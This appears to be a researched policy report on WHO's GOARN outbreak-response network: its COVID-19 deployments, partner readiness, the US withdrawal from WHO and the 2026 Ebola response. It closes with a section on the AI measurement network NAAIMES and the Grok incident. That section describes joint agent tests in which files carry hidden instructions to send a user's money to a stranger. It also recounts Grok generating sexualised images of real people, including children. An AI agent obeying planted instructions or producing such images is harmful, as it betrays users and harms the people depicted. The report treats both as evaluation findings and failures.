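The drop from 24 to 2 somewhat exaggerates the loss of ordinary help, because the first-quarter figure includes a large joint mission to China. Still, GOARN made only 11 deployments to the region in the last nine months of 2020, when many health services were dealing with the disease for the first time.

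Thirty-four partner institutions supplied the experts. Sixteen of them were among the Western Pacific's 73 partners, so more than three-quarters of the region's own partners sent nobody to a COVID-19 response there.

The worldwide figure of 249 is less certain because Salmon and colleagues describe it as experts in one passage and as deployments in another, so the number of individuals may be lower. CDC reports 210 experts from about 40 partners by December 2021, including some who helped remotely. If the two counts are comparable, GOARN sent most of its people in the first two years.

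The biggest gap in the data is the number of requests. Salmon and colleagues write that requests increased during the pandemic, but do not say how many there were or how many went unfilled. Without those figures, it is unclear whether, in the second quarter of 2020, countries asked for fewer people, partners offered fewer, or experts were ready to go but unable to travel. The debriefings are also incomplete because they covered WHO staff and experts who deployed, but not people whose employers kept them at home. Two of the four authors, Salmon and Loi, also worked for GOARN at WHO, so they had good access to the records but were assessing their own operation.

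### Five obstacles

Closed borders were the most visible obstacle. Governments changed their visa, vaccination and quarantine rules, often at short notice, and airlines cancelled flights. Some experts fell ill or tested positive after WHO had selected them. All this created exceptional work for the administrators arranging travel. These obstacles were separate from correlated demand, because they would have delayed even experts who were not needed at home.

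Senior people were scarce because demand for them was correlated across countries. Experts who would normally have gone abroad were running or advising the response in their own countries, so opening the borders would not have freed them. Salmon and colleagues report that these commitments at home shrank the pool and forced GOARN to send some people with minimal international experience.

Countries also began asking for longer stays as the pandemic continued. According to Salmon and colleagues, the median stay exceeded GOARN's usual four to eight weeks in most quarters. The overall median was 36 days, which is within the usual range, probably because so many of the deployments were short missions in early 2020. Many experts could not leave for longer stays, especially while their own countries were responding to the pandemic.

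Some focal points did not realise that GOARN was still sending people, and WHO had to explain this to them. This obstacle had little to do with how many experts were free. It was probably also the easiest to remove, since a few phone calls might have produced offers from institutions that had assumed the system was closed.

Many of the candidates partners offered did not meet the stated requirements, so a count of offers would have overstated how many suitable experts were available.

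No published figures show how many deployments each obstacle prevented. Border closures and domestic outbreaks came in the same few months, so their effects are mixed together in the quarterly totals. Most likely, the closures caused much of the sudden collapse in deployments in spring 2020, while home countries' own needs caused the longer-lasting shortage of senior people.

Salmon and colleagues recommend relying more on partners within the same region, since neighbours have shorter journeys and often simpler visa rules. But this could make correlated demand worse, because an infectious disease is quite likely to hit neighbouring countries at the same time.

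### Two missions to China

All 19 deployments to China were for two joint missions of WHO and the Chinese government. The first team visited Wuhan in February 2020 to learn how China was responding to the virus. The second went in January and February 2021 to work with Chinese scientists to trace the virus's origin.

The first team waited less time to visit the centre of the outbreak than WHO's experts had in 2003. But in March 2021 WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said members of the second team had told him they had difficulty getting raw data. As during SARS, the experts depended on what the host government chose to show them.

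These missions made up more than a fifth of the region's COVID-19 deployments. Their main purpose was to gather information, not to fill a shortage of staff in China. Institutions may have released people for them during a global emergency because an epidemiologist who learns how a new virus behaves can help their own country as well as the one they visit.

### Advice from a distance

Remote support lets an expert help abroad without leaving home. In the mission to the Federated States of Micronesia and the Marshall Islands, it strengthened a small field team but did not replace it. A senior colleague remotely advised two experts in the field, who could travel only after border restrictions had eased and more flights were available.

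This is the only such arrangement that Salmon and colleagues mention among the 89 deployments. CDC's worldwide total also includes remote work, and some of the British rapid support team's deployments were remote. Neither source shows how much of the help was remote, but in the Western Pacific remote help seems to have been rare.

Remote support deserves more use in a pandemic because experts can provide it in short sessions. In the two-country example, B could not spare an epidemiologist full-time once it had its own outbreak, but it might still spare a senior one for an hour each evening to review the day's data with a less experienced team in A. The laboratories that identified the SARS virus had already shown that specialists could work on several countries' problems from their own laboratories.

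Remote advice also makes better use of junior staff. GOARN had plenty of offers from people without enough experience, but too few from experienced people. Pairing junior staff with experienced remote advisers would make some of those offers useful. But somebody still has to be on site to examine patients and win the trust of local officials, and an adviser in the middle of a national emergency may not have even an hour free.

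### How many partners were ready

For *Outbreak response capacity of the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network* (2024), Parry, Campbell and colleagues asked GOARN's partners in Asia and the Pacific in 2022 what stopped them from sending people. In May they held two online discussions, which 66 people from Western Pacific partners attended. They used the concerns raised there to write a survey, which they sent in July to all 85 partners in WHO's Western Pacific and South-East Asia regions.

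Forty-seven partners (55%) replied. The response rate was 77% in South-East Asia but 48% in the Western Pacific, and the replies came from 13 of the two regions' 48 member states. Most respondents were from universities and government bodies.

| Answer | Partners, out of 47 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had sent staff abroad with GOARN since joining | 21 | 45% |
| Could send someone immediately | 19 | 40% |
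| Were interested in virtual deployment | 31 | 66% |
| Had staff or members who had taken part in GOARN training | 17 | 36% |
| Continued the pay of staff who deployed | 18 | 38% |
| Gave staff leave to deploy | 17 | 36% |
| Arranged cover for their work | 9 | 19% |
| Had no measures to help staff deploy | 14 | 30% |

GOARN depends on employers to continue pay and arrange cover for the staff they send, yet fewer than two in five partners said they continued pay, and fewer than one in five said they arranged cover. Some of the others may never have needed to, since over half had not sent anyone. But these answers suggest that many institutions joined without preparing to do what membership involves.

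Partners also complained of contractual problems and slow approval inside their own institutions. Staff had families and routine work, the requested deployments were too long, and emergencies in their own countries came first. Only the last of these problems arises because many countries need their experts at once. The others can delay help in any outbreak, as when a university takes weeks to approve a trip.

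The 40% figure for partners who could deploy immediately is probably too high for the two regions as a whole. Institutions with little interest in GOARN were less likely to reply, and if none of the 38 that did not reply was ready, the share falls to 22%. The partners also judged their own readiness, and nobody tested it by sending a request. An institution could truthfully say it was ready and still be unable to help if its own health ministry asked for its staff the same week GOARN did.

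At least two of the study's authors worked for WHO, and the research was partly meant to inform GOARN's new strategy. The study is more reliable as a list of obstacles than as a measure of capacity. The interest in remote work is still encouraging, with 31 partners wanting to try virtual deployment, compared with 19 that could send someone immediately.

### The first GOARN strategy

GOARN had worked for more than 20 years without a formal network-wide strategy when its Steering Committee began preparing one in October 2021. The committee agreed on the main themes in June 2022. The preparation included a survey of focal points, 28 interviews, and workshops with Oxford University's Saïd Business School. Workshop participants imagined four versions of the world in 2030, all with limited international cooperation. In one, countries that had suffered from the unequal response to COVID-19 built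 up their own capacity, and governments looked after their own people first.

The resulting strategy for 2022–2026 has four themes: working more closely with communities, supporting the emergency workforce, improving the tools and research used in outbreaks, and getting partners to collaborate more. Under the last theme, WHO acknowledges that long deployments and the lack of reimbursement for experts' time discourage partners. It proposes mapping what each partner can do and developing new ways to deploy people.

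WHO left the practical details to a separate implementation plan. It also admitted that nobody had specifically sought countries' opinions, even though the network goes only where countries invite it. Mapping and reimbursement would make ordinary deployments easier, but would do little to free an expert whose own country was in the middle of a pandemic. New forms of deployment, such as remote work, might do more.

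In May 2023 committee members and selected partners agreed to organise the network into smaller groups with a common location, language or speciality. Dearing and colleagues report that 18 of Australia's 25 partners took part in their first meeting that November. Some had sped up the search for candidates by passing on GOARN's requests through messaging apps and keeping an informal roster of interested colleagues.

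Salmon and colleagues recommend that every partner have a roster like this, which might have reduced the number of unqualified candidates during the pandemic. But in 2020 the most experienced people on these rosters would still have been busy with the response in their own countries.

### The Global Health Emergency Corps

WHO launched the Global Health Emergency Corps at the World Health Assembly in May 2023. The corps mainly organises people who already work for national governments, rather than forming an international team of responders. It consists of the emergency experts in each country's ministries and agencies, as well as the networks that connect them, including GOARN.

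Each country is supposed to organise its experts into three levels. The emergency workforce is the largest and includes full-time staff and others who can leave their normal jobs when needed. Surge teams form the level above and can help elsewhere in the country or abroad. The top level consists of senior officials who know their counterparts in other countries and can compare plans with them quickly. WHO projects that at least 70% of the corps will work at the national level.

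The framework starts from correlated demand, though it doesn't use the term. WHO assumes that in a pandemic "every country will prioritize the needs of its citizens", so it wants countries to have enough trained people of their own. It also wants countries to organise these people in similar ways, so that teams can work together if any are free to travel. WHO asks governments to commit their surge teams to international responses, but this is voluntary.

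Connected leaders could also help by stopping an outbreak before it reaches every country. In the framework, WHO imagines that a corps in January 2020 would have recognised the danger early and acted together, possibly saving millions of lives. This is speculation, and it requires governments to agree on costly measures within days. But the logic is sound, because if a few countries contain the outbreak, the others still have experts to lend.

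According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *WHO and partners activate Global Health Emergency Corps for the first time*, WHO and its partners first activated the corps in October 2024 to respond to outbreaks of mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox. WHO worked with IANPHI to identify staff shortages in national institutes and with GOARN to map who was going where. It also arranged a call in which technical leaders from affected and unaffected countries compared control measures. The activation was useful practice, but mpox was an easier problem than COVID-19 because many countries had few or no cases and could spare people.

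GOARN had returned to its usual scale by April 2025, when WHO (2025) reported 29 GOARN experts working across five operations, including responses to mpox in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and dengue in Cabo Verde.

### Rehearsing a pandemic

WHO has since tested the corps in two simulated pandemics. The first, Exercise Polaris, took place on 3–4 April 2025 with more than 15 countries and about 350 experts. Its stated aims included practising how countries call on outside experts and surge teams, according to *Global Health Emergency Corps* (Dowell, 2025), a presentation to the heads of national public health institutes.

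The fictional disease was "mammothpox", a virus that scientists had caught from a frozen woolly mammoth. The Independent's *WHO tests the world’s pandemic response with fictional ‘mammothpox’ outbreak* reports that on the second day, participants learned that some countries had closed their borders while others kept them open, and that intensive care units were overwhelmed worldwide. Much the same conditions had kept GOARN's experts at home in 2020.

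WHO declared the exercise a success. In its news release, which the Saudi Medical Journal reprinted as *WHO brings countries together to test collective pandemic response* (2025), Tedros said the exercise proved the world was better prepared when countries led and partners connected. But the release omits how many experts the countries requested and how many their partners could have supplied, and without those figures readers can't judge whether the pool worked.

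Exercise Polaris II, on 22–23 April 2026, came closer to testing this. About 600 experts from 26 countries and areas responded to a fictional bacterium that had spread to 27 countries. WHO's *Countries showcase global health emergency response and coordination capacities* (2026) reports that Malaysia's team had to manage simulated shortages of clinical and laboratory staff. Organisers also surveyed partner agencies during the exercise and used the answers to simulate matching countries' needs with available help.

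WHO's account gives no results from the matching, but WHO promises a report on the lessons. The most useful result would be the number of needs that no partner could meet. Even that number might understate the shortage in a real emergency, because partners in an exercise can offer epidemiologists without having to release them from their jobs.

In May 2026 WHO launched a strategy for the corps that aims to have 10% of the health workforce in every country organised, trained and connected to respond to emergencies by 2030 (*Building an emergency-ready health workforce by 2030*, 2026). This addresses correlated demand more directly than a larger GOARN could. If countries A and B each trained five more epidemiologists who normally did other work, both could handle a shared outbreak without borrowing anyone, and each would have more people to lend when only the other was in trouble. But every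 government has to pay for its own reserve, and the countries most likely to need GOARN's help are often the least able to afford one.

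## Dependence on WHO and the United States

GOARN borrows many of its experts from a small group of partners and relies on WHO for money, staff and access to countries. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has supplied more experts than any other organization outside WHO. When the United States left WHO in January 2026, WHO lost a major donor and GOARN risked losing its largest outside source of experts.

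### Where the experts come from

CDC reported in December 2022 that it had made 842 GOARN deployments to 61 responses since 2000, more than any organisation except WHO. It gave GOARN's total as 3,500 deployments, so CDC's share was about 24%.

CDC's true share of the experts GOARN has sent may be higher, at about a third, if a smaller total from 2020 is more accurate. That year, UN Bonn's *Two Decades Tackling Global Health Emergencies Together* counted just over 2,300 experts, almost 900 of them from institutions in WHO's European region. GOARN is unlikely to have sent the 1,200 more people needed to reach the larger total by the end of 2022, because it sent only about 250 for its COVID-19 response. The larger total probably includes something the smaller one left out, such as WHO's own staff or repeat trips.

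CDC also made contributions that deployment counts don't include. Ray Arthur, who led its centre for detecting outbreaks abroad, sat on GOARN's Steering Committee. In 2000, while on loan to WHO, he was asked to lead the response to Ebola in Uganda with two WHO colleagues. CDC staff designed training and worked on Go.Data, a tool that responders use to collect and analyse outbreak data.

The Western Pacific records cover 408 deployments to, from or within the region and show in more detail who supplies the experts. The shares below come from Salmon and Effler's counts.

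| Supplier | Deployments, 2000–2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| WHO's Western Pacific office | 39 | 10% |
| CDC | 38 | 9% |
| ARM Network, linked to an Australian master's programme in applied epidemiology | 30 | 7% |
| National Institute of Infectious Diseases, Japan | 26 | 6% |
| GOARN's secretariat in Geneva | 24 | 6% |
| Next five partners | 70 | 17% |
| Other 54 partners | 181 | 44% |

The top three of the 64 partners supplied 26% of the deployments, and the top ten supplied 56%. Twenty partners supplied only one deployment each. The offices and teams of WHO, which hosts GOARN, supplied 69 deployments, or 17%.

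CDC looks less important here than in the worldwide figures, partly because the data include 226 deployments that started within the region. CDC supplied 21% of the 182 deployments that came from elsewhere. Australia and Japan have a similar weight within the region, supplying 63% of the deployments that started there.

These shares are approximate because the records seem to miss some deployments. CDC listed 49 deployments to Asia outside Taiwan for SARS alone, more than the records show for CDC in 24 years, although some of those people may not have been deployed through GOARN. Similarly, Matsuzawa, Takagi and colleagues (2025), in *Japan’s contribution to strengthening global health emergency workforce capacity*, count 50 people whom Japanese partners sent between January 2020 and May 2025, but the regional records show only 47 deployments from Japan since 2000.

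### Why new partners may not replace old ones

An institution can belong to GOARN for years without sending anyone. South Korea has three partner institutions, including its national disease control agency, and none had deployed anyone through GOARN in 15 years of partnership, according to Kim and Tak (2025), in *Opportunities and aspirations*. The agency did host training, and it lent the Operational Support Team an employee for a year, who helped screen candidates for other missions. South Korea's partners also made two offers during Uganda's 2022 outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of the Ebola virus that struck West Africa.

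Offers do not always lead to deployments either. Japan's partners made 147 offers to send those 50 people, about three for each person who went. Japan has tried to make offers easier through a national centre, set up in December 2022, that coordinates its 19 partners, and a mailing list that reaches more than 200 experts available at short notice.

Australia has paid to strengthen the network itself. *Beyond deployments* (Salmon, Christopherson and Williams, 2024) describes how the country's foreign ministry funded GOARN posts in two WHO regional offices. The officer in the Western Pacific post helped 21 new partners join between February 2020 and mid-2024. During the pandemic, the ministry also supplemented the incomes of Australian experts who could not otherwise have gone on long missions. No other GOARN partner did this. Salmon, Christopherson and Williams all worked for the ministry's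 health security centre, and Salmon held the Western Pacific post, so they were describing their own programme. Still, the programme shows that a government can make more willing experts available by topping up their pay.

Japan and Australia could therefore replace some of what CDC supplied, but they needed years of spending and organisation to build their present capacity. Most new partners have not yet done the same.

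### The United States leaves WHO

President Trump signed the order to leave WHO on 20 January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026 after a year's notice. The US health department's *Fact Sheet* cites WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its lack of independence as reasons for leaving. The US government ended all funding for WHO, recalled the staff and contractors it had placed in WHO's offices, and stopped taking part officially in WHO's committees and technical working groups.

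In recent years the United States had paid WHO an average of about $111 million a year in dues and $570 million in voluntary contributions. The combined loss of about $680 million a year is nearly seven times the target for the contingency fund that WHO created after the West African Ebola epidemic. But these payments supported all of WHO's work, and HHS does not separate out emergencies, so its figures do not show how much the emergency programme or GOARN's support team lost. HHS also does not say how many people it recalled, and its list does not cover WHO's own employees.

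HHS doesn't mention GOARN by name either. GOARN's members are institutions, so they don't automatically lose membership when their country leaves WHO. CDC's formal status is unclear, but its practical role has certainly shrunk. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the federal government used to join WHO's weekly calls about health emergencies, but by late January 2026 California's health department was joining them instead. The Trump administration has also barred federal officials from coordinating with WHO, according to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *A New Ebola Outbreak Spreads Through Conflict and a Weak U.S. Response*. A GOARN expert works on WHO's team under a WHO contract, so a CDC employee could hardly deploy through the network while that ban applied.

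CDC has also lost some of its own capacity. Its Global Health Center lost its director and some other employees in staff cuts in 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Lawrence Gostin, a law professor who directs a centre affiliated with WHO, told the newspaper that the administration had "decimated" CDC's global health capacities. That may be too strong, since CDC still had more than 100 people working in countries affected by Ebola that summer. But if CDC has fewer experts overall, a change of policy towards WHO would not give GOARN back all the experts it lost.

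California announced on 23 January 2026 that it would join GOARN, and Illinois, New York City and New York State followed by 10 February (Cullinan, 2026, *WHO Welcomes US States to its Global Disease Outbreaks Network*). Global health experts saw the states' decisions as partly a symbolic protest against the US withdrawal from WHO, but also as practical (Ravelo, 2026, *What’s behind US states joining WHO’s outbreak response system*).

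Much of the practical benefit of membership is information. New York City, for instance, wanted direct access to GOARN's partners and outbreak news during the 2026 football World Cup. New York State also promised to share its laboratories and skilled staff. These departments might eventually send experts, but for now their membership mainly shows that American institutions can stay connected to GOARN when their national government leaves WHO, which hosts the network.

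### Ebola in 2026

Soon after the withdrawal, on 15 May 2026, laboratories confirmed an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola, in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. No vaccines or treatments for this species were readily available, and armed conflict made the area dangerous to work in. WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May, the first since the United States left. By 20 October Congo had reported 9,704 confirmed cases, including 4,687 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Kenya* (2026), and only the West African Ebola epidemic had been larger.

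The United States responded quickly, but largely outside WHO. *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (Michaud and Kates, 2026), a brief from the health policy organisation KFF, found that the country mobilised about as fast as in the 2014 and 2018 outbreaks. CDC activated its emergency operations centre two days after the virus was confirmed, compared with 110 days in 2014. By 19 June the government had pledged $375 million, about 41% of what all donors had pledged for the joint plan by WHO and Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency. But it was the first time the United States had responded to a major Ebola outbreak without formally coordinating with WHO.

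CDC (2026) said on 17 May that it was working through its existing relationships with the Congolese and Ugandan health ministries. Think Global Health's *Ebola Recalls Why the U.S. Needs a Foreign Health Service* (2026) credited CDC's permanent country offices with keeping the US response going. However, CDC had fewer staff where the need was greatest. In July it reported 23 field staff in Congo, which had thousands of cases, and more than 100 in Uganda, which had recorded 21 cases by late August. GOARN could have given CDC another way into Congo, although security fears had also kept American staff away from the front lines there in 2018.

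Sources told Health Policy Watch that the directive not to deal with WHO officials was hampering American experts (*US Support for Ebola Response is Unclear Amid Opaque Funds Disbursement*). The sources were anonymous, but their complaint is plausible because WHO was one of the two agencies leading the international response.

GOARN took part in the response without CDC's usual coordination with WHO. WHO's *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026), a situation report with data up to 23 August, lists GOARN among the organisations providing experts, laboratory support and logistics. The report does not give the number of experts GOARN sent, so it does not show whether other partners filled the gap.

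The size of the outbreak is poor evidence that they failed to. By late August, Congo had 22 laboratories that could test more than 3,000 samples a day, but only 400 to 500 were arriving, so laboratory capacity was not the main constraint. Contact tracing was weaker, with teams seeing 82–86% of the people they needed to monitor against a target of 95%. More epidemiologists might have helped, but fighting blocked access to some areas, and some families refused safe burials. More than half of the deaths in the latest week had occurred outside Ebola treatment facilities. WHO concluded that adding capacity was not consistently reducing transmission.

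### GOARN's activity since the announcement

Too few figures are available to tell whether GOARN's worldwide deployments rose or fell in 2025 and 2026. GOARN had 29 experts in the field in April 2025, more than twice its long-run daily average, but the US withdrawal did not take effect until nine months later.

The best recent figures come from the Western Pacific partners' meeting, which WHO and South Korea's disease control agency hosted in September 2026. More than 100 experts from 56 institutions attended. WHO reported that the region's partners had supported nine experts on six missions so far that year, including responses to measles outbreaks in Viet Nam and an HIV outbreak in Fiji.

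The 2026 count of nine is normal for the region, even though it covers only part of the year. The region's own institutions made 226 deployments between April 2000 and the end of 2024, or about nine a year, and large emergencies such as West African Ebola raised that average. But WHO appears to be counting only experts from the region's own partners, and CDC was never one of them. Regional activity therefore seems to have held up, but the count provides little information about the loss of American experts.

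The region had 94 partners in 19 countries by then, about a quarter of GOARN's worldwide total. Those at the meeting listed the skills available among them and named three areas to strengthen:

- cybersecurity and the resilience of critical infrastructure
- water, sanitation and environmental health
- biological, nuclear and radiological emergencies

The cybersecurity work would aim to protect essential systems, including healthcare networks, from digital disruption. GOARN's partners were identifying a gap in their skills, so countries cannot yet count on the network for this service.

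### Is GOARN a network or part of WHO?

GOARN's exposure to the US withdrawal from WHO revives an old debate about its relationship with WHO. Mackenzie and colleagues ask whether GOARN is a formal WHO initiative or a network in which WHO is just one partner. They cite Ansell, Sondorp and Stevens (2012), who examined whether GOARN is an independent network or an instrument of WHO, and who had also worked on the 2011 evaluation of GOARN.

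The formal arrangements support both views. Partners dominate the Steering Committee and can ignore any request, but they would struggle to run a mission without WHO's staff and money.

Most partners told an external review that they were comfortable with this balance, and most recognised WHO as the dominant partner. Their views deserve some weight because they supplied the experts and had worked under the arrangement. However, they answered before WHO's slow response to Ebola in 2014 and long before the US withdrawal. Asking partners would also have missed any institution that stayed out because it disliked WHO's role.

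The main argument for a strong host is legitimacy. A government may be wary of experts from a foreign power but accept them from an organisation it belongs to. CDC, for example, has explained that GOARN lets it join responses in countries that have not asked it for help directly. If even the largest national supplier gains access this way, a small university probably gains much more.

GOARN also benefits from WHO's country offices and its place in the UN security system. During the pandemic, WHO's regional, country and Geneva staff worked together to get experts through changing entry rules. An independent GOARN would have to build or buy these services. When the Ebola response alarmed GOARN's partners in 2014, they asked WHO for stronger leadership.

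The first argument against relying on WHO is that GOARN shares its budget. GOARN needs little money compared with WHO as a whole, but it has no obvious way to protect its share when WHO loses a major donor. Tight finances had already limited the Steering Committee's meetings.

GOARN is also affected by WHO's political disputes. In its stated reasons for the US withdrawal, HHS complained about WHO as a whole and did not mention the network, but the withdrawal cut the network's largest outside supplier off from WHO. Politics can affect WHO's technical work too. According to the National Academies, a Chatham House panel advised WHO to separate its technical departments from its governance departments and to appoint a deputy director-general to protect the integrity of technical work. The panel also assumed that having elected regional directors made WHO less effective in outbreaks.

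When WHO fails, GOARN fails too, as in 2014, when the network's partners could not escalate the Ebola response themselves. WHO acted much faster in 2026, declaring an emergency before its expert committee had met. This weakens the objection to relying on WHO but does not remove it, because GOARN still depends on WHO's leaders to make the right decision.

An independent GOARN might have kept CDC as a partner. HHS says the United States will continue to work directly with partners outside WHO's structures, which could in principle include a separate outbreak network. But the administration has mostly pursued agreements with individual governments. By February 2026 it had signed health memorandums with 16 countries, all in Africa, offering continued support in return for immediate access to information about outbreaks. The administration might therefore have had little interest in any multilateral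 network. An independent GOARN would also have lost its access to WHO's country offices, whether or not CDC stayed.

WHO therefore still looks like the better host. The US withdrawal is a stronger argument for drawing experts and money from more governments than for choosing another host. Australia has begun to help with this by funding GOARN posts directly.

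## The network of AI institutes and the Grok incident

The closest counterpart to GOARN in AI is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each takes part through an AI institute or a government office that does similar work. The members study how to test AI models and sometimes run tests together. One member coordinates the network, because no international organisation hosts it as WHO hosts GOARN.

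There is no public record of NAAIMES handling an emergency. It had an opportunity in January 2026, when people in many countries were using the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. Governments reacted within days, but they used media regulators, prosecutors and bans.

### From safety to measurement

Governments agreed to form the network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. It launched in San Francisco that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its *Mission statement* (2024) set four priorities: research on AI risks, testing, shared guidance on interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The statement did not mention responding to incidents.

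The United States was the network's first chair. The *Fact Sheet* (2024) on the launch, from the US standards agency NIST, describes a joint research agenda on AI-generated content, to which governments and foundations committed more than $11 million. One aim was to develop safeguards to stop models from producing sexual images of people without their consent, the harm that Grok caused on a huge scale about a year later.

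In 2025, after the British and American institutes had rebranded, members discussed renaming the network. Yoo (2025), in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*, reports that some members opposed the change and the proposal failed. Members had agreed to the change by December, when they met in San Diego, and Britain took over the lead as Network Coordinator.

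According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), the new name reflects the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It also describes the members' work better than the old one. Dropping the word "safety" suggests the members have little interest in a broader role such as managing emergencies, though the network never had that role.

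The United States remains a member, and NIST, its institute's parent agency, published the network's agreed principles in early 2026 in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. But the United States did not take part in either of the joint tests the network ran in 2025.

### Staff, money and emergency plans

The institutes were small when the network began. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, put most of their annual budgets at around $10 million. Britain's institute was the exception, with about £50 million a year. The more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff, mostly technical experts, and the EU's AI Office expected to have about 50 people working on safety. These figures are two years old and came partly from private conversations with officials, so they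 are only a rough guide to the institutes' present size.

Ten institutes of 30 people each would have had 300 staff. CDC alone kept well over 200 people in West Africa each day at the peak of the Ebola response. An institute of 25 that lent two people would give up 8% of its staff.

NAAIMES has published no crisis procedure, shared roster or agreement to lend staff. It may have private arrangements, but in 2024 it had few formal ones. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) found no stated procedures for admitting members or making decisions. They thought the network was better understood as a group of separate bodies than as a single organisation. Britain has since become coordinator, but no public document allows it to call on other members' staff.

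Of the network's members, the British and American institutes have come closest to lending staff. In 2024 they agreed to explore exchanging personnel, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. Such exchanges can build skills and trust, but they are usually planned well ahead and would not by themselves get anyone to a crisis.

Some members are working on incidents separately. NIST, the US standards agency, held a workshop on them in May 2026. Its slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish everyday exchanges of safety knowledge from formal reports to a government body. The Future Society (2026), a non-profit that works on AI governance, concluded from a series of expert discussions that people detect AI incidents too late and that the capacity to respond exists only on paper.

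### Three joint tests

An evaluation is a set of tasks that shows what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves. The network's first joint evaluation, in November 2024, was a pilot by American, British and Singaporean experts. They tested the academic knowledge of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, its tendency to make things up, and its command of several languages. They found that small differences in method could noticeably change the results.

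The second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and every other member except the United States took part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025).

The third exercise was the largest. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full method and lists 70 contributors from nine members. Participants tested agents, which are models that can use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity.

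For Singapore's part, the members prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into eight other languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. In a few, the request was vague, for example because the named recipient shared a name with someone else. A safe agent would refuse the malicious tasks, ignore the hidden instructions and ask the user to clarify the vague requests.

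Singapore ran the main tests on its own software and sent the results to the other institutes. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea translated tasks and marked the agents' behaviour in their languages. France and South Korea also tried other models and settings. Two AI models also marked the same results, so the members could compare their marks with the human ones.

| Model | Role | Result | Average | Range across languages |
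|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, larger, closed | Agent | Passed the task | 46% | 33–57% |
| B, smaller, open | Agent | Passed the task | 23% | 14–35% |
| C, larger, closed | Marker | Disagreed with humans | 23% | 15–36% |
| D, smaller, open | Marker | Disagreed with humans | 28% | 23–41% |

The members did not name the models. An agent could fail a task by doing something dangerous, but also by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use its tools, so the low pass rates don't mean that the agents acted dangerously in most tasks. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed for practical reasons. Each result comes from a single run, and translation errors broke some of the tools. The disagreement between human and AI markers is a more useful finding, because an institute short of staff during an incident would be tempted to leave the marking to a model.

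Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity tests on two more models, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. They varied the agents' settings to see which ones affected the results. Doubling the amount of text an agent could use in each attempt produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test computers affected 13% to 40% of the tasks the agents failed, so the scores may understate what the agents could do.

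The exercise shows that institutes can split a technical job and combine the results without anyone travelling, much as the SARS laboratories did in 2003. Few institutes employ people who can judge an AI agent's behaviour in both Kiswahili and Korean, but the network could find them. South Korea and Singapore then ran their own test of whether agents leak data during everyday tasks (Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026)).

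However, the members planned all these tests in advance and chose the models themselves, while the SARS laboratories worked during an outbreak. Nobody knows how long NAAIMES members would need to examine a failing model together, especially if its developer did not want to help.

### The first best-practice document

The network's members met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a major machine-learning conference. They had just completed the network's first best-practice document. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the document is meant for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments.

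*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers tests that software marks. It advises evaluators to decide exactly what they want to measure and then choose existing tests that measure it. They may need to try different prompts to find out what a model can really do, and they should check a sample of the automated marks against human judgment.

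The document leaves out several kinds of test, including tests of agents, tests of a model's safeguards, and even simple checks of whether a model refuses harmful requests. It is therefore of little direct use for an incident like Grok, where the safeguards failed. The network may cover these tests later, and it plans to pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

### What happened with Grok

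Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network X. In late December 2025, users discovered that Grok would undress real people in photographs they uploaded. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated around three million sexualised images in January, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children (Gilmour, 2026, *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*).

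On 2 January a statement in Grok's name blamed "lapses in safeguards" for images of minors and promised urgent fixes, according to Reuters' *UK demands answers from Grok over AI misuse* (2026). By then the images had spread widely on a public social network, so governments learned of them easily.

Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026), an article on a law and policy site, lists what they did next. They used very different powers:

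| Authority | Action | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia and Indonesia | Banned Grok | Control over access within the country |
| Ofcom, Britain's media regulator | Opened an investigation of X on 12 January | Online Safety Act |
| Britain's data protection regulator | Opened an investigation of xAI by 3 February | Data protection law |
| European Commission | Ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok | Digital Services Act |
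| France | Widened an existing inquiry and raided X's Paris offices | Search of premises |
| Brazil's chief prosecutor | Gave X five days to stop the images | Threat of legal action |
| California's attorney general | Sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter | State law |

India demanded compliance reports, and US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores. xAI responded by blocking the images where they were illegal, but users elsewhere could still make them.

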